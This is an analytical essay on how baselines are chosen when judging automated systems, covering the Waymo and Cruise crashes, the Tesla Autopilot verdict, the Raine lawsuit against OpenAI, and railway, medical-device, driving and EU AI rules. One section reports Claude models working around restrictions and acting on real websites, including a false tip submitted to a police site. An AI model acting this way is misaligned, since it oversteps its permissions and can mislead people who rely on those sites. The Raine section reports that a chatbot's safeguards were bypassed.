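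Waymo also says that ReD can model how a driver anticipates danger and avoids the conflict altogether. The paper only partly answers the objection about approach speed. In its three main scenarios, the researchers set the starting speed, and the simulated driver's preferred speed equals it. A driver who starts at 25 miles an hour therefore has a reason to stay at 25, and the model can't show whether 15 would have been wiser.

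ReD's driver gives some weight to plans that would reveal more about the situation, which can matter when something blocks the view. An earlier model from the same line of research dealt with driving past such obstructions, and the new paper's supplement includes a test with limited visibility. In the three main scenarios, however, removing the weight on revealing plans made almost no difference. The paper's proposed future work includes better reasoning about road users who are hidden from view and a way to represent how drivers notice somebody stepping out from the side, both of which are relevant to the case of the child behind the van.

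A simulation that judges earlier caution would have to begin before the danger appeared and take its approach speed from careful drivers on similar streets, and somebody would first have to decide which drivers count as careful. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay in a transport newsletter, is sympathetic to this stricter standard, which it associates with the safety researcher Phil Koopman, but describes several problems with it. Professional drivers differ in how much they slow down near parked cars. If reviewers define reasonable caution only after a crash, they can always say that the car should have been more careful. Operators might respond by avoiding busy streets. A stricter standard could also delay cars that would save lives, as Marchant and Bazzi warned.

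The essay takes the harm from delay most seriously, but points out that if regulators relied on this argument alone, they would have to approve any car that beat the average, however it behaved around children. It proposes fixed requirements for places where the danger is obvious in advance, such as school zones during school hours. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car detected and how it responded, and regulators would commit beforehand not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault.

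## Comparisons made after an accident

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo soon said that an attentive human driver would have hit her much harder. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, replied that a careful driver would have approached the scene differently. Both claims compare the car with a human driver, and both may be right.

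### The Santa Monica crash

Two federal agencies are investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of transport accidents, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety. The fullest official account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published on 3 March.

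The car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It had then turned left and driven north along 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went round its front and ran across the road, passing behind a large SUV. The car was doing 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier.

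Early accounts differed on several details. The police first reported a collision at about 7:40 with no injury, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which described the SUV as double-parked and noted a crossing guard and other children nearby. The NTSB later reported that the SUV was in the queue.

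The NTSB's account does not include the speed at impact, but Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts it at under 6 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the report Waymo had to file with the regulator, lists 6 mph. Waymo also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver". The model appears to be NIEON, Waymo's simulation of an alert driver.

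Koopman replied in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that a child running out between stopped cars is no surprise during school drop-off, so a careful and competent driver would already have adjusted to the risk. Waymo's model leaves out that earlier caution. He made a similar point to Axios in *Robot vs. human*, saying that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. He also suggested that a careful driver might have taken another route.

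### How much the approach speed mattered

A simplified calculation shows how far apart the two comparisons are. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it has braked. Waymo's car went from 17 mph to about 6, so its braking removed

17² − 6² = 289 − 36 = 253

A car that braked equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl if its initial speed had been at most 15.9 mph (√253), only 1.1 mph lower than the Waymo's.

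Waymo's figure for the human driver can go into the same calculation. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 removes only 93, or 37% of 253, so the simulated human brakes over only the last 37% of the distance. If both brake at 0.7 g, which is hard braking on a dry road, the Waymo braked for about 12 feet and the human's brakes took hold 0.3 seconds later. Keeping that delay and changing the approach speed gives:

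| Driver | Approach speed (mph) | Speed at impact (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's car, as reported | 17 | about 6 |
| Waymo's car | 15 | stops in time |
| Waymo's car | 25 | 19 |
| Attentive human, according to Waymo | 17 | 14 |
| Same human | 25 | 25 |
| Same human | 15 | 11 |
| Same human | 13 | 6 |
| Same human | 11 | stops in time |

Waymo compares the first row with the fourth, which have the same approach speed but different reactions. Koopman's careful driver belongs in one of the last three rows, depending on how much that driver would have slowed down. A human doing 13 mph would have hit the girl about as hard as the Waymo did at 17, and one doing 11 would have missed her. So the Waymo's quicker reaction made up for approaching about 4 mph faster. Koopman's argument is strong if careful drivers pass a school queue at 11 mph, but drivers doing 15 would have hit her harder than the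 Waymo did.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **Waymo's figures are right.** If the car was really doing 16.5 mph when it began to brake, the stopping threshold falls to 15.4 mph, and at 17.5 it rises to 16.4. An impact speed below 6 mph also raises it.
- **Braking is equally hard in every row,** and starts at the same place for the Waymo whatever its speed. In reality a slower car covers less ground while its driver or computer is reacting, which would raise the thresholds slightly.
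- **The girl appears when the car is in the same position.** If she had instead run out at the same moment by the clock, a car that had held 15 mph since the end of the slower zone would have been up to 3 feet further back.

The last assumption is the most artificial. A driver who had been slower all morning would have reached the queue at another time and probably never met the girl. That would also have prevented the collision, but only by luck, so the driver would deserve no credit for it. Fixing the girl's position relative to the car removes this luck from the comparison.

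Another mistake concerns the 15-mph zone. Newton (2026), in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, wrote that the car had probably exceeded the limit inside the zone, since it was doing 17 mph so soon after leaving. It might have, but the NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone. On the assumptions above, the car traveled about 28 feet between leaving the zone and braking, and it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph in that distance with very gentle acceleration. Newton also wrote that the NTSB had found that the car did not behave recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

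The same gap in the record affects Waymo's defence. A speed of 17 mph in a 25-mph zone looks cautious and doesn't fit Koopman's image of a robot obliviously driving at the posted limit. But the car had recently turned a corner and left a slower zone. If it was staying at 17 mph because of the children and the queue, it had already taken some of the care that Koopman wanted. If it was still accelerating to 25 mph, it had not, and the girl was lucky to run out before it reached that speed.

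### Other drivers people had in mind

Others compared the car with worse drivers. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, said that Waymos obey the speed limit and many people in school zones don't. He said a faster car would have done much more harm. The table supports this, since an attentive human driving at the legal limit of 25 would barely have begun to brake before the collision. A Santa Monica parent and street-safety campaigner made a similar argument in Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*. The Teamsters union, which represents drivers, wanted California to suspend Waymo's permit, so its alternative was a street without Waymos.

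Riggs's comparison concerns the drivers whom robotaxis would replace, so it is relevant to whether Santa Monica should want more robotaxis or fewer. It can't settle NHTSA's question, which is whether this car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children. For that, the useful comparison is with the same car approaching more slowly. Lawyers would call the slower approach an untaken precaution. It would have caused very little delay here, since driving a 300-foot block at 15 mph instead of 17 takes 1.6 seconds longer. A rule that made the car slow down beside every line of stopped traffic would cause far more delay, and the case for it would depend on how often people step out of such lines.

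Waymo has not released the evidence outsiders would need to check its claim. The Robot Report noted that the 14-mph figure is hard to verify without video. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that the video could also show what the girl was doing before she emerged. If a camera recorded her getting out of her parents' car, the conflict arguably began before she reached the gap, and both the Waymo car and the simulated human driver should have started reacting earlier.

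NHTSA asked Waymo for video of the 30 seconds before the collision and for an explanation of the car's decisions and how it sets its speed in school zones. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the questions but not the answers.

By September 2026 the NTSB had not published a probable cause for the Santa Monica accident. Its investigations are slow. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report on a separate inquiry, into Waymo robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, to take 12 to 24 months. NHTSA has also been investigating the school bus problem, and in November it opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Neither school bus investigation determines whether the car in Santa Monica was going too fast.

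### Cruise: a good first second and a bad next one

A company can also choose which part of an accident to compare. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. She was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

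Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The review treats the first impact and the dragging separately. A comparison with a human driver is fairly favorable to Cruise at the first impact, because anyone would have had very little time to react to a person thrown into the lane. It is less favorable for the dragging, because Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

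Koopman's 2024 paper on the crash looked at an even earlier stage. The first collision happened in the next lane, in view of the Cruise car's sensors, and he argued that a robotaxi should recognise an accident beside it and respond before anyone lands in its path. The accident therefore allows three comparisons with a human driver, and the robotaxi arguably does worse in the first, about as well in the second and much worse in the third.

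Cruise's first public statement described the other driver's collision and the Cruise car's hard braking but left out the dragging. The statement could mislead even if everything in it was true, because it covered the stage at which the car did comparatively well and omitted the stage at which the car's own decision added to the woman's injuries. The reviewers found that Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. They blamed the company's failure to explain it properly on poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, among other failings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

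After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo employee in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. By then the girl had walked away. NHTSA is examining Waymo's response after the impact as well as the car's approach. Given the Cruise case, it would be worth establishing what the car and the employee would have done if she had been trapped underneath.

### Benavides: whether any car could have stopped

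In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the verdict was wrong, that it would appeal, and that "no car in 2019, and none today, would have prevented this crash". McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of speed. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

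Tesla's claim compares its car with other cars at the moment of danger. The claim may well be true of emergency braking, because car makers generally let a driver override the automatic systems by pressing the accelerator. But the plaintiffs objected to what Tesla did before that moment. They argued that it should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, should have monitored their attention better, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. For that argument, the relevant comparison is with the same Tesla with Autopilot unavailable on that road. Whether this would have saved Benavides Leon depends less on the car's brakes than on whether McGee would have kept his eyes on the road, as he might have if he had known that nothing else was steering. He testified that he had trusted the system to help him if he made a mistake.

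The jury's verdict concerns only this crash, so it does not establish that Autopilot makes driving more dangerous on average. An appeal court can reverse the verdict.

### Raine: what a chatbot's other answers prove

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. In an amended complaint, they also allege that OpenAI had weakened its rules by replacing an instruction to refuse to discuss suicide with one to stay in the conversation.

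OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death was devastating but that ChatGPT did not cause it. It said that he had shown signs of serious risk for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, for using ChatGPT as it was designed to be used, and that the company had no explanation for the last hours of his life. These claims come from the two sides' filings and statements, and none is a court finding.

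One of OpenAI's arguments, that the user was already at risk of suicide, raises a proper counterfactual. If he would probably have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT was not a but-for cause of his death. But a history of risk is weak evidence for that, because most people with suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. The law may also protect a vulnerable user as fully as any other.

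The 100 referrals to help may show that the safeguard often worked, but the family is complaining about the occasions when, on their account, it did not. The referrals provide little evidence of what would have happened if the chatbot had also ended the last conversation. The terms of use concern his conduct and matter mainly to how a court might divide responsibility.

If the parents can prove that OpenAI weakened its rules, they can use the same chatbot under its earlier rule as an unusually good baseline. OpenAI had already used that rule, so nobody could call it hypothetical or technically impossible. The parents would still have to show that a refusal would have made a difference to Adam, who might have gone elsewhere or talked to somebody at home.

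### When nothing much happened

Accident reviews usually start from the harm, so an incident that did little harm may get little attention. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use", which describes occasions when its Claude models acted on real websites without anyone intending it. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

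One case, which *Fortune* reported that month, involved a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip there in July, and the police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

The incident caused almost no harm, but Anthropic's controls had little to do with that. The model had already sent the tip, nobody at the company noticed for weeks, and the police's filter caught it. If the tip had been more plausible or the filter weaker, detectives might have spent days on a false lead or questioned an innocent person. Reviewers who compare what happened with the intended result, in which Claude sends nothing, will place the failure at the moment of submission. The experiments on near misses showed that people tend to look only at the harm instead,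 which in this case would leave them almost nothing to investigate.

Anthropic avoided that mistake when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That would be excessive for one piece of spam, but it is reasonable given what the same behaviour could do on another website.

### Testing each link in the chain

Reviewers can make their comparisons more disciplined in two ways. The first, Why-Because Analysis, is a method that the computer scientist Peter Ladkin and his colleagues at Bielefeld University in Germany developed in the 1990s, mainly for aircraft accidents. The analyst draws a graph with the accident at the top and works downwards by asking why each event happened. Two tests control what goes into it:

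1. **The counterfactual test.** An arrow may run from A to B only if B would not have happened without A, with everything else as close as possible to the real events. Ladkin took this idea from the philosopher David Lewis.
2. **The completeness test.** The causes listed under B must together be enough to produce it. If B could still have failed to happen, something is missing from the graph.

In the Santa Monica collision, the girl's run into the road, the SUV that hid her and the car's speed of 17 mph all pass the first test, because changing any of them would have prevented the impact. The car's reaction time fails the test if the alternative is an attentive human's, since by Waymo's own figures a human driving at the same speed would also have hit her. Reaction time does belong in a graph of why the injury was minor. An analyst who doesn't specify whether the top of the graph is "the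 car hit her" or "the car hit her at 6 mph" will mix Waymo's answer with Koopman's.

The completeness test then requires the analyst to explain the car's speed, for example by asking what rule the software used to choose it, whether that rule took account of queues and children, and why Waymo's engineers thought it adequate. A company's public account tends to stop at the child who "suddenly" appeared. Under Why-Because Analysis, a graph that stopped there would be incomplete while another branch remained unexplained.

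However, the method doesn't specify which alternatives to test. "If the car had not been doing 17 mph" could mean 16.5 mph, at which it would still have hit her, or 15, at which it would have stopped. An analyst who takes the closest alternative literally will test 16.5 and remove speed from the graph. Testing 15 instead requires a reason, such as the speed limit in the neighbouring zone. Like the courts' but-for test, the first test also fails when two causes were each sufficient, so an accident like the two merged fires needs separate treatment.

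### Searching for the worse version

Why-Because Analysis explains what happened. Gordon Woo, who models catastrophes for the insurance industry, wants reviewers to examine what nearly happened too. In *Downward Counterfactual Search for Extreme Events* (2019), he proposed changing the circumstances of a past event one step at a time, with each step making the loss worse. He looks at these downward counterfactuals because disasters are rare, so a record of actual losses is a poor guide to how bad the next one could be. Many disasters that seemed unprecedented had a milder predecessor that could have turned out as badly.

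A small change in timing would have made the Santa Monica collision worse. If the girl had run out 0.3 seconds later, with the car about 8 feet closer, the Waymo itself would have hit her at about 14 mph. If she had run out half a second later, it would have hit her at 17 mph without having braked. Further changes could have the car doing 25 mph, the legal limit, or the girl under the car when it moved to the kerb, as in San Francisco. But if she had appeared less than a tenth of a second earlier, the car would have stopped in time, and there would have been no investigation, statement from Waymo or reply from Koopman.

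So the severity of this accident depended on fractions of a second that nobody controlled, while the car's behaviour was the same in every version. Reviewers who consider only the injury are partly judging luck. If they assessed the approach speed and the response instead, they would reach the same conclusions about the car whether the girl had escaped, been bruised or been killed.

Downward search, which looks for ways an event could have gone worse, can be as selective as any other comparison. A developer can use it to make an accident look mild ("a human would have hit her at 14 mph"), and a critic can use it to make a trivial one look terrifying, since almost any event leads to catastrophe if enough details are changed. Each change therefore needs a rough probability. It also matters who or what improved the real outcome, since the developer deserves credit for the car's brakes but not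 for a spam filter run by the police.

### Hindsight

In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, the safety scientist Sidney Dekker warns that a statement about what people could or should have done in an accident describes something that did not happen, and so does not explain what did. An investigator who stops at "they should have slowed down" has made a judgement without finding a cause. Reviewers who know the outcome see a series of decision points where somebody chose wrongly. The people involved saw no decision points, or many more of them, and their choices usually made sense given what they knew and were trying to do.

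His warning also applies to Santa Monica, but the car had no driver, so the view to reconstruct is that of the engineers who decided, months earlier, how it should behave near schools. They had to set a rule for thousands of streets without knowing about this queue or this girl. A fair reviewer would ask what they knew about children stepping out of stopped traffic, which alternatives they tested, and what disadvantages slower driving would have had. If they considered a lower speed and rejected it, their reasons at the time would be the best evidence about whether the rule was careless.

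The calculation above relies on hindsight. Its result, that 15.9 mph would have been slow enough, depends on where the girl appeared. If she had run out when the car was two feet closer, even 15 mph would have been too fast. Nobody can choose a speed for a street by working backwards from one collision, so a regulator would not have good reason to adopt 15 mph just because it would have been enough in January.

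Dekker's criticism is strongest against counterfactuals that assign blame. Ladkin uses counterfactuals more narrowly, to test whether one event depended on another, and leaves open who should have acted differently. Reviewers need that test because, to recommend any change, they have to believe it would have made some difference to an accident like the one they are reviewing.

### What one case can prove

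A single accident is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen. In October 2023, a robotaxi moved while a person was underneath it, which disproved any claim that robotaxis would always stay still in that situation. An accident can also reveal a mechanism, such as software misclassifying a frontal impact as a side impact, and one well-documented example may justify repairing a whole fleet.

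According to federal records that KQED cited, the Santa Monica crash was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. If such events happen independently, a count of two is compatible with a true expected number anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2. Two events are too few to show whether Waymos are safer or more dangerous around children than human drivers are. Critics who treat them as a trend are making the same mistake as a company that treats one gentle impact as proof of a safety benefit. Waymo's much larger record of injury crashes is better evidence about averages, though it doesn't separate out school streets at drop-off time.

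Koopman expects the public to judge robotaxis crash by crash, whatever the averages. A company can prepare for that by recording what a crash-by-crash review would need. In Waymo's case, only three facts are missing: the car's speed over the last hundred feet, the speed it was planning to reach, and when its sensors first detected the girl or the open door of her parents' car. With those, a reviewer could tell whether the car was already driving cautiously when she ran out.

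## Regulations that fix the comparison in advance

Waymo and Koopman could each choose a different human driver as the baseline after the Santa Monica crash because no rule specified which to use. Some regulators settle such questions before they assess a product, either by setting conditions that a baseline must meet or by writing the baseline into the law.

### Railways

French engineers have long used a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), under which a new rail system must be at least as safe overall as comparable systems already in service. French law now uses "equivalent" instead of "good", so official documents call the principle GAME. A 2017 decree applies it to metros, tramways and similar systems, and requires the comparison to account for advances in engineering practice and experience with the existing system.

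The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) contains a related rule for significant changes to railways. A company can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised technical codes, by estimating the risk directly, or by comparing its system with a "reference system". The reference system must meet four conditions:

- It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country concerned.
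- Its functions and interfaces are similar to those of the new system.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
- It runs under similar environmental conditions.

If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that it is at least as safe or add further safety measures.

Most of the favourable comparisons for the medical chatbot would fail these conditions. No regulator has found a web search acceptably safe for people with stroke symptoms. Last year's version of the chatbot would qualify only if a regulator would approve it again today. The nurse line could more plausibly count as proven, but it works differently, and its nurses make fewer errors than the chatbot.

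The company still has a lot of freedom. It chooses which of the three methods to use, and the independent assessor may not impose another. The company usually appoints that assessor, who can belong to the same organisation if sufficiently independent. It also decides whether a change is significant enough to need the full process. To stop companies from splitting a large change into small ones, the regulation requires them to count all recent safety-related changes they had judged not significant. This is a partial answer to the accumulation of risk across AI releases, because it covers changes to one system but not a series of rival products.

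Where no suitable reference exists, the regulation sets absolute targets for some technical failures. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with many deaths, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. For accidents that typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the figure is once in ten million hours.

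France's technical service for cableways and guided transport (STRMTG) is stricter about the choice of reference. Its *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022) requires the reference to have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. Dillon and Tinsley found that people treat lucky escapes as successes, and counting near misses guards against this error. The company must also list every difference between current engineering standards and those applied to the reference system, then correct or justify each one. It can never use an unsatisfactory system to justify a similar one, and it needs state inspectors to accept its choice of reference.

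The guide also forbids two kinds of trade-off. A company can't make up for a higher risk of derailments or fires by hitting fewer pedestrians. It also can't count the road accidents avoided when people switch from cars to the new tram, because this would inevitably reduce the safety of future systems. Suppose a tramway would kill three people a year but take enough cars off the road to prevent five deaths. Preventing those five deaths is a good reason to build the tramway, but it doesn't show that the operator has done enough to prevent the other three.

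### Medical devices and their ancestors

American law lets medical device manufacturers use a much weaker baseline. Most devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer compares its device with a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on sale, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent".

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains the test. The new device and its predicate must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

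A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, when the present system began, or one that the FDA cleared through a 510(k) comparison. The FDA can't accept a device as a predicate if it has removed the device from the market, or if a judicial officer has found the device to be misbranded or adulterated. But a recall alone doesn't disqualify a predicate. Unlike a railway reference, which must be acceptably safe, a 510(k) predicate only has to be legal.

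A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so comparisons form long chains. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traces 183 descendants to Mersilene Mesh, which was on sale before 1976. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. The FDA's website had no evidence of safety or effectiveness for two of them, both older than the system, and no summary for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details and presented no clinical data. The FDA may have seen more than it published, but outsiders can't check what evidence supports the chain.

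Each comparison in a chain can be reasonable even though the first and last devices have little in common. Suppose the FDA clears software that outlines tumours because it resembles software that measures them, and then clears software that finds tumours because it resembles the outlining software. The main danger of the tumour-finding software is that it could miss a tumour. The other two programs don't have this risk, so the measuring software's safety record provides little evidence about it.

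Muehlematter and colleagues found signs of this kind of drift in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), which examined devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third originated from devices without AI in the first generation. The AI's task also changed frequently along the chain, especially in radiology. The researchers considered this a safety concern, but their study is clearer evidence of weak comparisons than of harm, because only a few recalls up to then might have involved the AI components.

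### What recalls show

The evidence of harm is stronger for medical devices in general. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., *JAMA*, 2023) examined 156 devices that were cleared through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. The study identified predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

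Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that used a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall as matched devices (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

This is probably because related devices share faults or belong to types that often fail, not because citing a recalled predicate makes a device dangerous. If the manufacturer had cited a different predicate for the same design, it would have sold the same device. A rule against recalled predicates would therefore achieve little if manufacturers could cite a related device that hadn't been recalled. It would help more if they also had to show that they had corrected the original fault.

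A larger study by Everhart and colleagues, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023), suggests that such a rule would affect few manufacturers. Among 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018, about 94% cited no predicate with an ongoing recall. The 0.8% whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had none. The average recall rate, which here includes the less serious Class II recalls, was 11.4%.

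Comparing 510(k) with the FDA's full review is harder. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, studied 28,556 devices and found that 97% of the recalled ones had come through 510(k). A critic of 510(k) could quote that figure, and a defender could respond with the study's finding that manufacturers recalled devices with full premarket approval at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, or 7.3 times for high-risk recalls alone. The 97% largely reflects how many more devices use 510(k), and the higher recall rates largely reflect the greater danger of devices that require full review. Neither is an estimate of what would have happened to the same device on the other route.

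Full review doesn't guarantee safety either. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) reports that more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade had serious recalls. The researchers found no major characteristics consistently associated with these recalls, which suggested that devices need closer monitoring after approval.

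### The case for predicates, and attempts to improve them

The main advantage of 510(k) is speed. If a manufacturer improves the battery in a monitor that doctors have used safely for years, requiring it to prove everything again would delay the better version and teach reviewers little. In 2024, the median review of an AI device took 151 days through 510(k) and 372 days through De Novo, the route for new kinds of device without a predicate (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). Some of the difference must be because new kinds of device give reviewers more to examine.

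Of the 168 AI devices authorised that year, 159 used 510(k). Their predicates were recent, with a median age of 2.2 years. This does not necessarily keep the baseline up to date, because 137 of the 141 different predicates had themselves been cleared through 510(k) by comparison with older devices. Fifty of the 141 had no AI.

In 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, but it dropped the focus on age after public comments. An old implant may have decades of evidence behind it, whereas recently cleared software is more likely to have modern protection against hacking. Everhart and colleagues found that devices were slightly less likely to be recalled the older their newest predicate was, which also doesn't support a simple preference for new predicates.

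The FDA's 2023 draft instead recommends choosing a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established methods;
- meets or exceeds the expected safety and performance;
- has no unresolved safety problems in its use or design;
- has had no design-related recall.

These recommendations would bring 510(k) closer to the railway rule, but they aren't binding, and the FDA has not finalized the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed it as "Under Construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency's guidance priorities for the following year include AI and surgical robots.

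Generative AI fits poorly into a system of predicates because one model can perform many tasks that no earlier device performed together. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* calls the proposal a "competency-based approach". A competence test could work without a predicate, but someone would still have to decide what level of competence is enough.

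### Automated driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two baselines. It requires the government to publish safety principles aimed at ensuring that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use makes roads in Great Britain safer than they would otherwise be.

A fleet could achieve either aim without the other. Suppose that over a given distance ordinary drivers have 100 injury crashes and careful, competent ones have 40. A fleet with 60 would make the roads safer wherever it replaced ordinary drivers, but it would fall short of the careful driver. A fleet with 40 would match the careful driver, but if two-thirds of its miles were extra traffic, it would cause 120 crashes for every 100 it prevented.

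Parliament therefore chose the most demanding of the three human baselines used for robotaxis and added a test of the overall effect. A similar phrase already defines the British offence of careless driving, which means driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, but courts apply it to what one person did on one occasion. The Act doesn't say how to measure a fleet against its standard, so the safety principles have to. The government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

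The guidance accompanying United Nations Regulation 157 defines a similar driver numerically. The regulation covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise that another car is cutting in and 0.75 seconds more to start braking. Braking then takes 0.6 seconds to reach its full strength of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car travels about 19 metres before it begins to slow. If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated system should avoid it too.

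Engineers and regulators can check a system against these numbers without arguing about what a careful driver is. But timing starts when the other car moves across, so the model, like Waymo's NIEON, leaves out any earlier caution. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft relies heavily on the manufacturer's own safety case. This approach suits a much wider range of roads and situations but leaves more to the assessor's judgement.

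France applies GAME to automated shuttles, taxis and lorries that operate on set routes or in set zones. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) requires the reference to be another automated road system, normally with at least two years of good service. An approved independent body evaluates the choice of reference. As with trams, the operator can't count the safety gained when passengers switch from ordinary road transport. In France, Waymo could not offset a weakness in its cars with its strongest evidence, that they crash much less often than the drivers they replace.

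Until a suitable automated reference exists, the operator must carry out a separate safety study. When no recognised technical standard covers a danger, the operator sets a safety target from the accident records of other kinds of transport already in service, then adds a margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to its failures. Human drivers' crash records could therefore still help set the target.

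The operator must analyse each route, whatever the reference, because the dangers of a route depend on local traffic, speeds and road users. For a street like the one in Santa Monica, the operator would have to consider the school before the service began, when nobody yet knew where a child would run out.

### General-purpose AI

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, reduces some requirements when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a given type of serious risk. For example, the developer doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators to test for that risk.

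The developer chooses the reference, but under conditions that resemble the railway rule. Either the reference must have passed the full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office must have received the report, or the reference must have been on the market before the Code appeared. In both cases, there must be no other reasonable grounds for thinking its risks unacceptable.

The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models and for models whose full details, including parameters, the developer can access. A rival's closed model will rarely qualify. The competitor clauses in developers' own frameworks are very different, because they let a company act on its judgement of a rival's undisclosed safeguards.

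The new model must then meet three conditions. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. And the developer must not know of any difference in design, behaviour or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. A new flagship model will usually fail the test-score condition if its relevant abilities have improved, so the shortcut mainly suits smaller models and modest updates.

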